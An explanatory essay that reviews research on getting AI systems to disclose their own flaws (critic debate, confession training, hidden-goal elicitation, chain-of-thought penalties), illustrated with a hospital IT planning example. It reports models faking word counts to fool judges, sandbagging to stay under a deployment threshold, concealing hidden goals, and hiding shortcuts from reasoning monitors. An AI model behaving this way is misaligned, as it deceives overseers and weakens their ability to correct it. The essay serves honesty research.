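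The generator here learns from the judge's mistakes, unlike in an ordinary debate. A critic that wins with invented flaws weakens the generator's reason to remove real ones. In the earlier example, exposing the untested backups lowers the plan's chance of approval by 25 percentage points, and the rival has a 90% chance of exposing them. If the rival objects only to real flaws, testing the backups raises the chance of approval by 22.5 points on average. If the rival can also convince the head of IT of an invented flaw 40% of the time, a plan with tested backups still loses 10 points on average, so testing them raises the chance by only 12.5 points.

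### Fixing a flaw instead of admitting it

Kenton and colleagues' generator learned to give more correct answers, so it had fewer flaws to disclose. This is the first of the five responses open to the hospital's proposer. The improvement isn't evidence that the generator became more willing to admit its remaining flaws.

The task gave the generator no reason to admit an error. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a generator that admitted its answer was wrong would lose everything, just as it would if the critic exposed the error. In terms of the earlier rule, A, the loss from admission, equals E, the loss from exposure. Admission is worthwhile only when A is less than qE, which is impossible here because q can't be more than 1. The critic could still push the generator to fix its errors or hide them better. The weekend move is different because the head of IT can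 approve it even after hearing that the backups are untested, since it may still be the best plan available.

Mistakes were also easy to fix, because the generator only had to reason better, not find hospital staff to restore a database. In another experiment, the researchers told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and the generator went back to solving the problems, which the researchers suggest was the easier way to win. If a correct answer had taken days of work and a single sentence could have persuaded the judge to accept a wrong one, the generator might have learned to mislead the judge instead.

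A result from a smaller training set points in that direction. When the generator was trained on only a fifth of the questions, its mathematical skill carried over less well to new questions, but its ability to convince the judge suffered much less. The researchers' explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on nearly any question, while each question needs its own mathematics. Similarly, a reassuring phrase about nightly backups would work for any hospital, but each hospital has to test that it can restore its own data.

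### Looking for admissions in the transcripts

Kenton and colleagues print five sample exchanges, chosen to illustrate particular behaviors. None contains a plain admission that the answer might be wrong.

The closest case comes from the version of the generator instructed to deceive, early in training. The problem is to find the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root all differ after rounding down, and also differ from the number itself. The generator tries several cases, reports that none works, and then answers 1024 anyway. Its working shows that the answer is unsupported, but the generator doesn't point this out. In similar early solutions, it sometimes revealed its instructions, with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." These disclosures were accidental, and they disappeared as training made the generator solve the problems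 correctly.

One exchange does contain an advance defense. The problem was to find the values of x that make three expressions a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The usual method can fail when the first term is zero, so the generator raised that case, checked it and showed that it gave no extra solution. This is a refutational message with a good answer. The critic then attacked that passage, claiming that the check contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the criticism, but a less careful judge might have concluded that the generator had exposed a real weakness. A proposer trained against a critic like this one could learn to leave such checks out of its visible plan even when it had done them.

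The version with a reply gave the generator a second chance to concede something. In the one example, the critic vaguely asks the judge to look hard at a derivative, and the generator replies that the criticism is "baseless." The solution was correct, so there was nothing to concede, but the prompt also told the generator to argue against the critique as hard as it could, and it would have lost the reward by conceding. Against the weak judge, the generator began using bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its replies. Debaters given such instructions are in the same position as those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who could not abandon their assigned statement.

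### Flaws the critic cannot see

In the mathematics task, the critic could find any mistake by working through the question on its own, so it didn't need the generator's private reasoning. A critic could find the hospital's missing hours for switching back in the same way, but not the untested backups.

Using one model for both roles may help a little, since the critic might recognize where a model like itself tends to cut corners. It would still have no information about one hospital's maintenance history, so at most it could ask. Kenton and colleagues' second critic prompt is similar. Under it, a critic that finds no error is supposed to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needs checking. A rival could likewise point out to the head of IT that the plan doesn't mention test restores. But if the critic raises a doubt about every plan, as Kenton and colleagues' critic had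 nearly learned to do, the head of IT may stop following up.

The studies in this section measured false claims, tone, answers to direct questions, fraud and accuracy. None was designed to count how often a system volunteers a flaw in its own proposal with and without a rival present, so their results don't settle whether a rival would make the weekend plan's proposer more candid.

Kenton and colleagues' design could answer the question with a few changes. Researchers would give the generator a private note containing a fact that counts against its plan, and would let the judge approve a flawed plan when the alternatives are worse. They would then sort the trained generator's proposals into the five responses, from fixing the flaw to making a minor admission, and compare the results with no critic, a critic that reads only the plan, and a critic that also reads the note. If candid disclosure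 increased only in the last case, the hospital would do better to give its rival the maintenance logs than to look for a more capable one.

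## Rewarding AI systems for admitting flaws

If a rival can't see the maintenance logs, the weekend plan's proposer has almost no reason to mention the untested backups. Developers could instead reward the proposer for disclosing flaws, so that its honesty no longer depends on what a rival might find. OpenAI published a method for this in December 2025, and other researchers have since trained models to report on themselves in different ways.

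### A second output graded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. It works like this:

1. The model answers a request, and graders reward the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
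3. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated can admit it and keep any reward it got by cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line that rewards people for turning themselves in.

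OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as breaking instructions or making up facts. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior that went unreported must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have left 11% of its misbehavior unreported.

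One experiment trained a model using a judge that was bad at counting. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong. These labels fooled the judge increasingly often as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

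Barak and colleagues explain why a model might fool the judge about its answer but not about its confession. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more on average. Denying the cheating in its confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

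### Where confessions fail

According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous, or the model hadn't noticed its mistake and so couldn't confess it.

In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that the misbehavior broke an instruction, and less likely to express uncertainty about whether the misbehavior had happened.

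Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The test warned the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it did so to stay under the limit. These reports left out the reason, which matters most to a judge, and they resemble the partial confessions people make.

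Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still miss problems nobody thought to ask about. The hospital's proposer could correctly report that its plan covers every department and finishes by Monday, as instructed, without mentioning the backups. The head of IT could reduce this risk by, for example, instructing each proposer to disclose anything it read in the files that would make a careful reader less likely to approve the plan.

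### Honesty or thoroughness

Other alignment researchers doubt that the confession training made the model more honest. OpenAI's tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answers but didn't clearly tempt it to lie in its confessions. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they checked its errors from that stage. The training may simply have made its confessions more thorough. OpenAI also didn't repeat the word-count experiment without confession training, so the model's admissions might have improved anyway.

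A more thorough report would still help the head of IT. But the hospital's proposer may benefit from hiding the backups, and the tests give little evidence about a model in that position.

Some critics also doubt that honesty is always the easiest way to score well. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the judge notices a subtle flaw the model left out, and a 5% chance that it misunderstands an honest explanation and marks the report down. The model then does best by listing a few small problems and leaving out the subtle one. The untested backups are easy to explain, so the judge would be much less likely to misunderstand an admission about them, but without the logs it couldn't tell if the model left them out. If a report that merely looks complete gets full marks, admitting that the backups are untested doesn't raise the score.

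Models may not need a separate place to be honest. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) note in *Split Personality Training* that researchers at Anthropic improved models' reports about themselves by training them to be more honest in ordinary conversation. The Anthropic researchers also tried training a special honesty-only block of text, but this worked no better, and models used the block to repeat lies they had told elsewhere.

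### Information the answer left out

If a model confesses to something its answer concealed, it knew enough to mention it in the answer. This is less certain for some confessions, because the model may discover the problem only when it checks its work. In the letter example, however, the model had already noted in its private reasoning that the word counts might not be exact.

The evidence is clearer when researchers supply the secret. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with instructions that included a hidden goal and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model acted as a tutor and had to send the student a suspicious link. The ordinary model always denied having goals beyond helping the user when asked afterward.

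Li and colleagues then trained the model on 385 school-level questions, each shown once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the model had to say honestly whether it was correct. None of the examples involved hidden goals, but the trained model nearly always admitted to having one. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1.

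Learning what the goal was took more questions. Li and colleagues split each goal into three details and recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, so a model that admits to having a secret may still reveal less than a third of it.

Asking about hidden goals also worked better than asking whether the model was causing harm. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful, though some of the hidden goals also weren't obviously harmful. The head of IT would probably learn more by asking what the proposer found in the maintenance logs than by asking whether the weekend move is dangerous.

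Half of the training answers were deliberately wrong, which seems to have mattered. A variant that trained the model only on the honest admissions, not the wrong answers, reportedly had almost no effect. GPT-4.1 already admitted factual errors when asked, so those examples gave it nothing new to learn. A hospital's developers would need to find cases where a proposer hides flaws and train it on those.

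Dietz and colleagues tried to reach information that a model had learned during training. They added a set of weights that stay off while the model writes its answer, so they can't affect the answer. The researchers then switch the weights on and ask the model to review what it wrote.

They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. For instance, it would add a country's population in parentheses because it had learned that this scored well. An outside reader could find the habit odd but couldn't know the reason. The table shows how often different reviewers flagged the answers that exploited a quirk and how often they cleared the ones that didn't.

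| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the added weights | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model itself, with the added weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap between 46.1% and 96.6% suggests that the model had information its answers didn't reveal, and the written reviews often named the specific quirk. The figures are somewhat inflated because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four prompts for each setup and reported the best. Still, the ordinary Llama is like a rival that can read only the plan, and adding the weights is like asking the proposer what it left out.

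Asking can also produce false admissions. In tests described in *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits nobody had trained it to have, such as making up citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% or fewer. A hospital could waste a lot of staff time checking a proposer's false admissions, so it should ask for the log entry behind each one.

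### A penalty that reached the admission

Google accidentally did the opposite of confession training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning, so the model was penalized for openly discussing them.

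Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that when a penalty depended on the model's reasoning, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

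If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore hid many shortcuts without removing them, although most were still visible in the reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model Google released.

OpenAI, too, accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of several models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, though OpenAI expects that enough pressure would cause one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, largely agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would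 otherwise have caused.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that light training pressure on a model's reasoning can improve its behavior. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that paper, emphasizes its other finding, that models under enough of this pressure learn to hide their intentions.

The parallel with the hospital is imperfect because a plan is written for a judge and private reasoning isn't. But a proposer that loses points whenever it mentions an untested backup is under similar pressure, and deleting the mention is much easier than testing the backup.

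### Three rules for scoring an admitted flaw

None of these studies involved proposers competing for approval, so the following comparison is reasoning that has not been tested. It reuses the invented numbers from the discussion of when disclosure is worthwhile. The fair deduction for the untested backups is 20 percentage points, and the chance of exposure is 90% if the rival has the logs or 5% if it sees only the plan. Suppose that arranging a test restore takes effort equivalent to 12 points for the proposer.

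The head of IT could count an admitted flaw fully, count it less than an exposed one, or score disclosure separately from the plan. One version of the second rule deducts 10 points for an admitted flaw and 25 for an exposed one. The other deducts 20 points for an admitted flaw and adds a 30-point penalty for concealment if the flaw is exposed. The table shows the average points the proposer loses.

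| Rule | If it admits the flaw | If silent, rival has the logs | If silent, rival sees only the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission counts fully | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Admission earns a discount | 10 | 22.5 | 1.25 |
| Concealment earns a penalty | 20 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Disclosure scored separately | 0 | 18 | 1 |

If admitted flaws count fully against the proposer, it would learn never to volunteer them. If the rival has the logs, the proposer would test the restore, because the test takes 12 points of effort and the expected loss is 18. If the rival sees only the plan, the proposer would say nothing. It might also learn not to look for flaws, since a proposer that never opens the maintenance logs can honestly report that it knows of no problem.

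Admitted flaws count less than exposed ones under either a discount for admission or a penalty for exposure. With the discount, a proposer whose rival has the logs would admit the flaw, because it would lose 10 points by admitting it and 12 by running a test. The head of IT would get a candid plan, but the backups would remain untested. With the penalty, the proposer would test restoring the backups instead. If running the test meant losing 25 points, the proposer would admit the flaw and accept the full deduction.

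Neither version helps when the rival sees only the plan. At a 5% risk of exposure, admitting a flaw would be worthwhile only if the total loss after exposure were 400 points, far more than a proposer can lose in one decision. The hospital would need a punishment that lasts beyond the decision, such as refusing to use that proposer again.

A proposer could game the discount with a vague admission such as "recovery testing has been limited," then claim it had already disclosed the problem when the rival raised it. The head of IT could refuse the discount unless the admission covered everything the rival later proved. Because of the penalty, the rival would gain by accusing the proposer of hiding flaws that don't exist, much as critics invent objections when the judge is weak. To prevent this, the head of IT could require evidence that the proposer had read the relevant file.

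**Disclosure is scored separately.** The proposer submits its plan and then a confession of what the plan leaves out, which never lowers the plan's score. Of these rules, only this one gives a proposer a reason to disclose the backups when its rival can't see the logs. But because the plan's score hasn't changed, the proposer would still learn to write a persuasive plan that omits them, which would mislead anyone who read only the plan.

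Whether the rule works depends on how the judge scores the report. If each verified flaw earned one point, a proposer could list 40 trivial ones, such as unfamiliar screens and a short wait at the help desk, and earn 40 points. Admitting to the untested backups would add only one more point, and that flaw might go unnoticed in the list, especially if an AI reviewer just repeated the list. Scoring the report by its most serious verified flaw would remove the reward for padding it.

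But rewarding admissions could encourage flaws. If admitting the untested backups earned 20 points without changing the plan's score, the proposer would score higher by leaving them untested and admitting it than by testing them. An accurate report on a sound plan should earn as much as an accurate report on a flawed one. The judge would then have to check claims that a plan has no serious flaws, which is about as hard as checking the plan itself. Admissions are much easier to verify, which is why Barak and colleagues expect honest ones to do well.

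Developers could avoid much of this difficulty during training by writing the maintenance logs themselves. They would know which flaws each log contained and could penalize reports that missed or invented any. It is uncertain whether the habit would carry over to a real hospital's logs, where nobody knows which flaws are present. It is somewhat encouraging that the honesty of Li and colleagues' model carried over from school questions to hidden goals.

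The separation must also hold when the decision is made. The head of IT will want to read the report before choosing, and may reject the weekend plan because of it. If developers then train the proposer on which plans won, admissions lower its reward again, as under the first rule. Admissions also lower its reward if the rival can use the report to attack the plan while the judge is still scoring it. Developers could instead train the proposer on the score its plan gets from a judge who never sees the report, and leave the head of IT free to use both documents.
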